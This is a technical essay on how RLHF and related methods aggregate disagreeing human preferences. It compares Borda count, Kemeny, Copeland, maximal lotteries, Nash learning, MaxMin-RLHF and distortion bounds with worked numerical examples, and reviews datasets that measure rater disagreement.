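The first term levels off once one response is clearly ahead, at a rate that depends on k, and the second keeps the rewards finite. An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the fitted gap favours the majority's choice. Bradley–Terry training also does this for a single pair, and the rules differ only once training adds up several pairs.

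In that sum, the new loss behaves more like the Kemeny rule than the Copeland rule. When the gaps are large, each pair counts in proportion to its majority margin, so a 75–25 split counts two and a half times as much as a 60–40 split, whereas the Copeland rule counts them equally. An and colleagues also show that a score computed from the fitted rewards approaches a count of wins minus losses, but in the model's own ranking, which may not match the raters' majorities. Their summary of the rules wrongly lists Kemeny as always choosing a Condorcet winner but not always a majority's first choice. This is impossible, because a response that most raters rank first is a Condorcet winner.

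The tests of these losses used simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a freely adjustable reward for each option and no language model or human raters. The Copeland-style loss found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority, but was unreliable when options were nearly tied. The Kemeny-style loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry training did. Bradley–Terry training reportedly stayed far from that ranking even when the simulated preferences followed a single scale of quality. This is surprising because the Borda and Kemeny orders should agree in that case. Sampling error or incomplete training may have contributed.

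### A lottery for an uneven cycle

The Copeland and Kemeny rules and the maximal lottery agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so showing how they differ requires a cycle. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

Each response wins one contest, so the Copeland rule produces a three-way tie. The Kemeny rule overrides the smallest majority and ranks them A, B, C. Plurality and instant runoff also choose A. The Borda count puts B first, with an average win rate of 55%, compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C.

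The maximal lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. B beats C by 50 percentage points, C beats A by 20 and A beats B by 30, which gives A, B and C these shares. To check the result, one can compare the lottery with each response:

- Against A, the lottery loses 30 points when it draws B and gains 20 when it draws C. The average is −0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 0.
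- Against B, it gains 30 points when it draws A and loses 50 when it draws C. The average is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0.
- Against C, it loses 20 points when it draws A and gains 50 when it draws B. The average is −0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 0.

No response beats the lottery, so no mixture of responses does either. Giving each response a third of the time would be worse, because a 53% majority would then prefer always getting B.

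Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt shows that these lotteries are the only rule meeting versions of Arrow's conditions for lotteries. The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility because it doesn't require collective preferences to be transitive. A third response can still change the relative probabilities of two others. In the uneven cycle, A is two and a half times as likely as B, but without C the lottery would never pick B.

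### Training as a game

A maximal lottery can be computed directly when there are three responses, but not when a language model can write almost anything. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a training method that approximates the lottery. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of raters who prefer one to the other. A preference model can represent cycles because it doesn't have to give each response a single score. On the lock-picking question, it can learn all three splits exactly, which no Bradley–Terry fit can do.

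Two policies then play a game. Each produces a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the predicted probability that a random rater prefers its response. Training looks for

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum of P(π beats π′) over all opponents π′.

The game is symmetric, so a policy can always get 50% by copying its opponent. At a Nash equilibrium, no opponent can beat the policy more than half the time. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no other constraints, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery.

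Nash learning is also less sensitive to which comparisons developers collect. Extra comparisons with the refusal can move B ahead of A under Bradley–Terry training, but they don't change the share of raters on each side of any pair, so an accurate preference model predicts the same splits. Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can affect it, however close they are.

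When preferences are cyclic, training against the latest version of the policy can cycle too. If the policy produces only A, the best reply is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Munos and colleagues avoid this by training against a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. They prove that the policy then approaches the equilibrium of a game that penalizes moving away from the reference model, at a rate proportional to 1/T after T steps. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which a neural network doesn't allow.

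Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a related method on the same simulated colour preferences they had used for standard training. With red, blue and green available, the trained Gemma model nearly always answered "blue", which is the Condorcet winner. It did the same when green was removed, unlike the model from standard training. When the preferences formed an even three-way cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time. The Copeland and Kemeny rules would also choose blue in the first two cases, so those results don't favour lotteries over either rule.

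Munos and colleagues tried their method on summaries of Reddit posts, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best version won about 60% of comparisons with a conventional RLHF model, but a version trained only against the initial model won 15%. They say the experiment was meant to show how to implement the method, not that it is better. Because the experiment used only one AI judge, it also doesn't test how well the method handles disagreement among people.

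### What a lottery does for minorities

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning gives varied answers exactly when no response is a Condorcet winner. In that case it uses at least three responses. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences without penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference model.

But the variation comes from cycles among majorities, not from the existence of a minority. On the lock-picking question, the 40% who want warnings never get their first choice, and neither would a minority of 49%. A Bradley–Terry policy would serve the 40% better, because it puts B first.

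Munos and colleagues also argue that the lottery responds more smoothly to changes in the population than standard training does. In their example of a nearly balanced cycle, a tiny change in one group's size switches the RLHF policy from always giving one response to always giving another, while the lottery barely changes. The lottery isn't always this stable. In the uneven cycle, suppose some of the 35% who rank the responses B, C, A switch to B, A, C. If 9% of the population switches, the lottery gives A 61% of the time and C 37%. If 11% switches, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the lottery always gives A.

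### Objections to random answers

If answers are chosen at random, two people who ask the same question can be treated differently for no reason connected with them. That seems harmless when the question is about a favourite colour, but less so when one person gets instructions and the other gets a refusal. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a single fixed answer can also be unfair, and their point is strongest when a question has several reasonable answers.

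Users can also ask again. If the uneven cycle described the lock-picking question, the lottery would give the full answer half the time. Someone who asked four times would have a 94% chance of getting it at least once, so the 30% chance of a refusal would do little to protect anyone from burglars. A developer could draw one answer per prompt and always repeat it, but users could still get a new draw by rewording the question.

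In practice, the penalty for leaving the reference model also adds randomness, even when there is a Condorcet winner. With a penalty of strength β, the equilibrium policy produces each response y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/β).

If the reference model produces the three lock-picking responses equally often, the results are:

| Penalty strength β | A (full answer) | B (answer with warnings) | C (refusal) |
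|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

With β = 1, B narrowly comes first although most raters prefer A. The penalty keeps both players close to the reference model, so each response mostly competes against the reference model's mixture of answers. The share of comparisons a response wins against that mixture is its Borda count. Nash learning with a strong penalty therefore behaves much like Borda count, the rule it is supposed to replace. It comes close to the maximal lottery only when the penalty is weak. Halpern and colleagues report that the maximal lottery has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility from anonymous comparisons.

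### A system that holds a vote

The Habermas Machine, the system whose votes Nasipuri and colleagues reused, keeps prediction and voting separate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political or social question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
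3. A personalised reward model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a statement.
5. The participants criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and vote on new drafts.

The Schulze method always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it compares chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. In the uneven cycle, A beats B directly with 65%. B can reach A only through C, by majorities of 75% and 60%, so that chain's strength is 60% and A ranks above B. The same comparison puts A above C and B above C, so the result is A, B, C. Exact copies of a draft can't change which view wins, which is useful when a language model writes the candidates.

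More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups tended to be less divided after the discussion. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

The comparison with human mediators tests the whole system, so the machine's advantage may come from better writing rather than better voting. Isolating the rule's effect would mean keeping the drafts and predicted rankings fixed and replacing the Schulze method with, say, Borda count. This is easy because changing the rule doesn't require retraining the reward model. The design would be harder to use for an ordinary chatbot, which has no written opinions from the people affected by each answer. The vote also depends on predictions,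 so if the reward model misjudges people with unusual views, the rule will count preferences they don't have.

### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each group of raters instead of looking for a single ranking that represents them all. It then looks for one policy that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. The paper motivates this with a lower bound on how badly a policy trained on a single reward model serves a group. The bound is larger for small groups with distinctive preferences.

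Developers don't need to know the groups in advance, but they must know which choices came from the same rater and decide how many groups to look for. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. During policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward at each step and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

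Suppose each lock-picking rater values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0. If the policy gives A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, both groups get an average of 1.33. Ignoring the usual penalty, no other policy gives the worse-off group a higher average. Group size doesn't matter, so the policy would be the same if only 1% of raters wanted warnings. This protects small minorities, but it can give a few unusual raters as much influence as everyone else combined.

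The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't put them on a common scale. Adding 1 to all of a group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, but it makes that group look better off. The best policy always gives B if the majority's rewards are 1 higher, but gives A two-thirds of the time if the minority's are 1 higher. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group, and that choice affects the policy as much as the raters' preferences do.

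Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2 on film reviews. They simulated a population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. These goals are compatible, so the test doesn't show what happens when the groups' goals conflict.

They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups. The method assigned every simulated rater to the correct group after four rounds. When one group was ten times as large as the other, a single reward model predicted 42% of the smaller group's choices, which is worse than guessing. On three datasets, GPT-4 judged answers by each group's preferences and chose the MaxMin model's over the original model's 54.5% to 60% of the time, depending on the group. A language model trained with a single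 reward model on the ten-to-one data won only 45% to 46% of the time when judged by the smaller group's preferences.

That contrast exaggerates the benefit, because Chakraborty and colleagues say the raters used to train the MaxMin reward models were evenly split between the groups. The MaxMin model beat a single reward model trained on an even split by 1 to 8 percentage points, on only 50 test prompts. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing goals can make such training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

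### Keeping the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward models that reproduces the raters' disagreement without identifying the raters or sorting them into groups. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. Five reward models are enough for the lock-picking question, three ranking the responses A, B, C and two ranking them B, C, A. Each reward model is then used to train its own policy.

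The set of reward models can stay fairly small. The paper proves that the average error in the shares can be kept to ε with a number of models proportional to 1/ε, so halving the error takes about twice as many. It also shows that developers can leave out extreme reward models with little loss of accuracy.

Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use such a set. A chatbot could show users several answers, combine them into one statement, choose the policy that fits a user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random. On the lock-picking question, a random pick would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, assuming each policy always gives its top-ranked response, whereas the maximal lottery would never give B. In the uneven cycle, the random pick's shares would be 40%, 35% and 25%, matching the group sizes, instead of the lottery's 50%, 20% and 30%.

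A calibrated set of reward models may still misrepresent the raters. If half the raters rank three responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every pair splits 50–50. A set of two reward models, one ranking the responses A, B, C and the other C, B, A, matches these splits and so is perfectly calibrated. Neither model puts B first, although half the raters do.

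## Can comparisons show which response is best for raters overall?

Voting rules work from rankings, but a developer may care more about how much good each response does. Economists describe this with utilities, numbers for how much each person values each option. If rater i values response y at uᵢ(y), the average utility of y is

U(y) = the average of uᵢ(y) over all raters.

On the lock-picking question, the rankings don't determine which response has the highest average value. Suppose each rater values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, so that A, the full answer, is worth 0.6 on average. If the 60% who prefer A value B, the answer with warnings, at x, then B is worth 0.4 + 0.6x on average. B is better if x is above one third. If the warnings annoy the 60% enough to put x below one third, A is better. Borda count picks B either way because it spaces each rater's responses evenly,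 which amounts to assuming that x is one half.

### The Pell Grant example in numbers

In the college-admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, suppose, for illustration, that mentioning the Pell Grant lowers utility by 1 point for each of 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for each of the low-income 20%. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 3.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out, so that answer gets a reward about 1.39 higher. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces both answers equally often, the trained chatbot mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

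Now suppose the low-income students gain only 2 points each. Mentioning the grant then lowers average utility by 0.4 points, so leaving it out is the better policy. The comparisons still split 80–20. A method that uses only comparisons gives the same result for both populations, so it is wrong for one of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any algorithm that always returns the same rewards for the same data, there is some population for which those rewards don't follow the order of average utility, even when the algorithm receives unlimited comparisons.

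Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted rewards can depart from average utility even when a majority prefers the better response in every pair. The lock-picking question is an example if the 60% value B at 0.2 and the 40% value the refusal C at 0.5. The average utilities are then 0.6 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.2 for C. This order matches the majority ranking, but Borda count still puts B first.

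Numerical ratings would avoid this problem, because an ordinary least-squares fit to raters' utilities converges to the average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. But this helps only if raters report their utilities honestly and use the scale in the same way, and one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9.

### When Borda count gets the average right

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the fitted rewards do follow average utility. Subtract a response's average utility from each rater's own utility for it, and call what remains the rater's deviation. The deviations must have the same distribution for every response and be independent from one response to the next. (A further mild condition excludes unusual distributions, and both the normal and the uniform satisfy it.)

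Under this condition, the chance that a random rater prefers y to z depends only on U(y) − U(z), and in the same way for every pair. A response with a higher average therefore does better against every other response, which gives it a higher Borda count.

The condition fits random error better than it fits conflicting values. In the Pell Grant example, opinions vary far more about answers that mention the grant than about answers that don't, so the distributions differ. Independence also fails, because a student who needs one answer about the grant will probably welcome another.

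An identity in the same paper shows what goes wrong in such cases. Let Fᵢ(t) be the share of responses that rater i values at t or less. Then

Borda count of y = the average of Fᵢ(uᵢ(y)) over all raters.

Borda count thus replaces each utility with its percentile among that rater's utilities. If those utilities follow a bell curve, this shrinks the differences between extreme ones. Going from an average response to one that is one standard deviation better raises the percentile from 50 to 84, while going from two standard deviations above average to three raises it from 97.7 to 99.9. The rater gains the same amount of utility in both cases, but the second gain counts about a sixteenth as much. If each rater's utilities were instead spread evenly over a range of the same width, percentiles would rise in proportion to utility and the two standards would agree.

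Flattening hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Suppose 1% of raters assign a utility of 200 to an answer that insults people they hate, and everyone else assigns it −1. The insulting answer's average utility is about 1, which is higher than that of a polite answer everyone values at 0.

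### What inconsistent choices reveal

So far each rater has always chosen the response they value more, so a slight preference and a desperate need look identical. Real people are less consistent, especially when they don't care much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat this inconsistency as evidence about the strength of preferences. They assume that rater i chooses y over y′ with probability

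σ(η · (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))),

where all utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with separate utilities for each rater instead of one reward for all.

The number η, which they call the temperature, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At η = 0 every choice is a coin toss. At η = 4.6 a rater picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, and as η grows further, raters choose consistently even between responses they value almost equally.

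The strength of raters' preferences now has some effect on the pooled data. Suppose mentioning the Pell Grant raises utility by 1 for 20% of students and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 80%, for an average gain of 0.12. With η = 1, about 53% of comparisons favour mentioning it. As choices become more consistent, the share falls to 51% at η = 4.6 and 42% at η = 10, and it would be 20% if everyone chose with perfect consistency. With enough raters, less consistent choices therefore give more information about average utility.

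The reason is that σ is nearly straight around zero. When differences are small, the probability of choosing a response rises in proportion to its advantage, so averaging the choices also averages the advantages. When differences are large, the curve levels off, so a rater who already chooses a response 99% of the time can hardly show a stronger preference by choosing it more often.

All this depends on every rater having the same η. If some raters are more careful than others, a careful rater's mild preference can look stronger than a careless rater's urgent need.

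### How much utility can a rule lose?

Even if no rule can always find the best response, a rule's distortion measures how far short it may fall. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. A distortion of 2 means the rule always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea of distortion in 2006 for elections in which voters report exact rankings. In those elections, distortion grows with the number of candidates even under the best rules. This is a problem when the candidates are responses from a language model, which can produce an unlimited number of them. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that utilities are weighted sums of a fixed number of features. The bounds then depend on the number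 of features, so adding duplicate responses doesn't worsen them.

Gölz and colleagues rely on random choices instead, and their bounds depend only on η. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of responses and let the number of raters grow without limit. They begin with training that has no penalty for leaving the reference model. If each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

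(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves exactly this bound. Standard RLHF follows Borda count, whose distortion is at most the square of it:

| Temperature η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda count |
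|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues use the third row as their example and call 2.34 quite a reasonable worst-case guarantee. Borda count's exact distortion is unknown. With three or more responses it is always above the optimum, and for large η it lies between roughly η and η²/4.

To prove that some loss is unavoidable, they construct a population whose comparisons carry no information about which response is best. With η = 4.6, suppose about 2.3% of raters value response S at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value S at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few strong preferences for S balance the many weak ones against it, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. S is worth about 2.3 times as much on average as any other response, but a rule that sees only the comparisons can pick it only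 by luck.

The guarantee for Nash learning comes from drawing two straight lines around the curve σ. For any responses x and y,

(share who choose x over y) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · U(x) − (σ(η) − ½) · U(y).

The same inequality holds for policies. Let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average utility. Since no policy beats x, the left side is at least zero, so U(y)/U(x) is at most η/4 divided by σ(η) − ½, which equals the bound above. Borda count compares its winner and the best response with the average opponent rather than with each other, so the proof uses the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

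Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than Borda count, but it can still choose a worse response. Suppose each lock-picking rater values their middle choice at 0.5. With η = 4.6, about 55% of comparisons between A and B favour A, so Nash learning always gives A, which is worth 0.6 on average. Borda count picks B, which is worth 0.7. With η = 1, only 48% favour A, because the minority feels more strongly about that pair, and both methods pick B.

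The ratio is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on where zero lies. The ratio of 0.7 to 0.6 is 1.17, but if both responses were worth 1 point more to everyone, it would fall to 1.06. Raters' choices depend only on differences between utilities, so no amount of comparison data can show where zero lies.

### What the reference model changes

Standard training also keeps the policy close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues model this as a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the two, and they prove that every policy trained with a KL penalty is also the best policy under some such limit. They then compare policies against the best one within the limit.

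Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, whatever the reference model, the limit and the way developers select pairs. RLHF does much worse, with a distortion that can grow exponentially in η. The following population, adapted from their proof, shows why. It again uses η = 4.6:

| Response | Value to 96% of raters | Value to 4% of raters | Average utility | Share of comparisons won against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
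| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

About 70% of raters choose X over Y when they see the two together. But suppose Z appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as either of them. Almost everything the reward model learns about X and Y then comes from their comparisons with Z. Y does slightly better in those, so Y gets the higher reward.

This does no harm if training can raise the probability of Z freely. But if the reference model produces X and Y about half the time each and Z almost never, the limit may let training move all the probability to either X or Y without letting it raise Z to a noticeable level. RLHF then favors Y, although the average value of X is about five times as high. With η = 10, the ratio can exceed 600 for a population of the same kind.

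RLHF's distortion can be even larger if the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently. For any η, Gölz and colleagues construct such cases in which the distortion has no upper limit. They worry this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs aren't independent draws, and the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than another one on the list.

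In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond by defending the standard method, which they call "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the rewards, and focus on the mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the model produced before RLHF.

The exponential result requires an extreme mismatch between the responses raters judge and those the reference model gives. In the example, raters spend nearly all their time judging a response that the reference model hardly ever gives. This can't happen if developers draw the compared responses from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how bad RLHF can be in that case, and the only lower bound they know for it is the one of roughly η. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models'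 answers have more reason to worry about a mismatch.

### Guarantees for groups

A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups of users. Their policy takes a user's groups as input, for instance from account settings, and can give different users different mixtures of responses. The groups may overlap, so training a separate policy for each one isn't an option. Their method achieves the same optimal bound for every listed group at once, with one comparison per user. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

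When group membership predicts taste, the method can do better than any single policy. In the paper's example, half the users value only the first of two responses, and the other half value only the second. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, whereas one that gives each group the response it values achieves 1.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the results with held-out ratings. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, so the best fixed mixture of coffees would have served that group 8% and 28% better, respectively. A second, exploratory test used ratings of six answers to one question, but a language model had generated the ratings.

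The coffee data is unusual because its ratings, if accepted as utilities, make it possible to measure average utility. The comparisons were simulated, so the test can't show whether real choices reveal the strength of people's preferences in the way the theory requires.

### What richer data would reveal

Pooling comparisons discards information about which choices came from the same person. Asking everyone the same question twice would distinguish raters who choose at random from raters who firmly disagree with each other. A second comparison on a different pair can also do this, since people with strong views on length, for example, will nearly always make the same kind of choice again.

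Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) and Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) prove theorems based on this idea for raters whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. With one comparison per rater, developers can't tell an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and developers can then optimise average utility or any other measure of welfare.

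Even when comparisons can identify the best response in principle, doing so may take a great deal of data. In the population where every pair splits 50–50, suppose each rater compares S with two other responses and makes the two choices independently. S wins both comparisons 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% for any other response, because its few supporters choose it both times. Reliably detecting that gap would take tens of thousands of raters for a single prompt.

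A developer would also need a rule that uses the extra information. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with several comparisons per rater, their lower bound still applies to every rule that picks a Condorcet loser (a response that loses all its head-to-head contests) with probability at most one divided by the number of responses. These rules include Borda count and Nash learning. The proof changes the population slightly so that S narrowly loses every contest but keeps its much higher average utility. To maximize average utility in that population, a rule must pick a response that a majority rejects in every comparison.

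Another option is to show raters three responses and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, unlike pairwise comparisons, best-of-three choices can reveal correlations between preferences, such as whether people who like one response also tend to like another. Halpern and colleagues add that this method also requires certain structural conditions.

In the pet example of Xu and colleagues, people split evenly between each pair of the messages "cat", "feline" and "dog", just as they would if they had three unrelated tastes. Only a choice among all three shows that the same people like "cat" and "feline", because cat lovers then split their choices between those two messages and "dog" is chosen most often.

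Some developers may already have such data. InstructGPT's raters ranked several responses at a time, and each ranking shows which of any three responses the rater liked best. Training loses that information when it treats the resulting pairs as separate comparisons. Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which can indicate how strongly a rater feels.

### Should average utility be the goal?

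Many social choice theorists would object to trying to identify the response that is best for raters overall. Arrow held that comparing one person's utility with another's has no meaning, and his conditions use only rankings. On this view, a developer should judge an aggregation rule by axioms such as unanimity or majority consistency, which can be checked against what raters reported and explained to raters whose preferred response lost.

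Gölz and colleagues admit that distortion has also been a poor guide to good rules. When voters report exact rankings and the rule must pick a single winner, plurality has the lowest possible distortion, though few experts on voting recommend it. Borda count and every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. The usual analysis assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1, so a voter's first choice must be worth something to them. But a compromise that everyone ranks second may be worth almost nothing to them, and distortion measures the worst case. Gölz and colleagues present random choices as a way to make the measure more practical.

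Average utility, even when measured perfectly, doesn't show how utility is distributed among raters. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies the raters' utilities instead of adding them, is also higher for the first. For one rater from each half, the product is 4 with the first response and 3 with the second. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility necessary but not sufficient.

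Defenders of average utility also have an axiomatic argument, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the members of a group choose rationally between lotteries, meaning that they maximise expected utility. If the group also chooses rationally in this sense, and is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so the argument applies to it fairly directly. But the argument doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them raises the same problem of comparing one person's gains with another's.

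The Pell Grant example is a hard case for anyone who relies on rankings alone. With only two answers to choose from, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies May's axioms, so the chatbot omits the grant however much the minority needs it. One can object to this without measuring anyone's utility, for example by arguing that students have a claim to information about aid they qualify for. The chatbot could also ask students about their family income and mention the grant to those who might be eligible.

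## How often do these problems appear in real preference data?

Aggregation rules can give different results only where raters disagree. Measuring how often they disagree requires several people to judge the same pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two such datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters preferred different responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters had strong preferences on both sides for 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

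These percentages depend on the number of raters. If every pair of responses split the population 88 to 12, two randomly chosen raters would disagree 21% of the time, but a panel of four would disagree 40% of the time. The MultiPref figure could therefore come from large majorities on every pair, which leave less room for aggregation rules to differ, or from many unanimous pairs and some evenly split ones.

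Ordinary datasets also understate disagreement. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement. Responses from language models also tend to resemble each other, so raters may never see the answers they would disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Choices varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled in the usual way included a traditional one. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised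 this to 60%.

### How much of the disagreement is stable?

Asking the same raters again would directly test whether disagreements come from taste or mistakes, but these disagreement rates come from asking different raters once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead read samples of disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not raters' mistakes.

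That is evidence against treating every dissenting choice as noise, but it doesn't show that the choices are stable. A rater who picks the shorter answer today might pick the longer one tomorrow. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes. Two raters who read an ambiguous prompt differently may want the same thing, in which case a clarifying question would help more than a voting rule.

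*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) provides some evidence of lasting differences. The researchers asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the researchers looked for cases where several people had asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

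Participants in PRISM agreed much more about the importance of some chatbot qualities than others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 on average. The importance of a chatbot reflecting their own values received an average rating of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The choice of aggregation rule is therefore likely to matter more for questions about values than for requests for facts.

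The five-country survey is harder to interpret because it gives each person a score averaged over several prompts. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two main value dimensions. If these were split evenly, the scores of people who chose at random among the three selected responses would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the spread between people could therefore be due to chance.

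### Why cycles are hard to see

Published counts of Condorcet cycles among people rating chatbot responses are very scarce, if any exist. So are counts of prompts on which Borda count and majority rule choose different responses. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become near certain on long lists if preferences are random enough, but the main public datasets couldn't confirm this for real raters:

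| Dataset | What each rater does | Raters | Why majority cycles stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Picks one of two responses | 1 per prompt | One choice doesn't reveal a majority |
| PRISM | Scores up to four responses | 1 per prompt | One person's scores can't form a cycle |
| MultiPref | Compares two responses | 4 per pair | A cycle needs at least three responses |
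| HelpSteer2 | Scores two responses | 3 to 5 per pair | A cycle needs at least three responses |
| Community Alignment | Picks the best of four responses | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Raters report only their first choice |

Preference data usually has one rater per comparison, according to Xiao and colleagues. Such data can contain loops, but those loops are weak evidence about majorities. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair among three responses. The recorded choices form a loop 33% of the time if the population has an even three-way cycle with two-thirds majorities, 25% of the time if every rater chooses by coin toss, and 24% of the time for the lock-picking question, which has no majority cycle.

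Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues published with their survey, has enough raters per prompt but records too little from each, only a first choice among four responses. Suppose a developer treats each choice as a win for the chosen response over the other three. Response X then beats response Y exactly when more raters chose X than Y, so the majorities follow the number of first choices and can't form a cycle. If every response was chosen at least once, a Bradley–Terry model fits these comparisons perfectly, with each response's reward equal to the logarithm of the number of raters who chose it.

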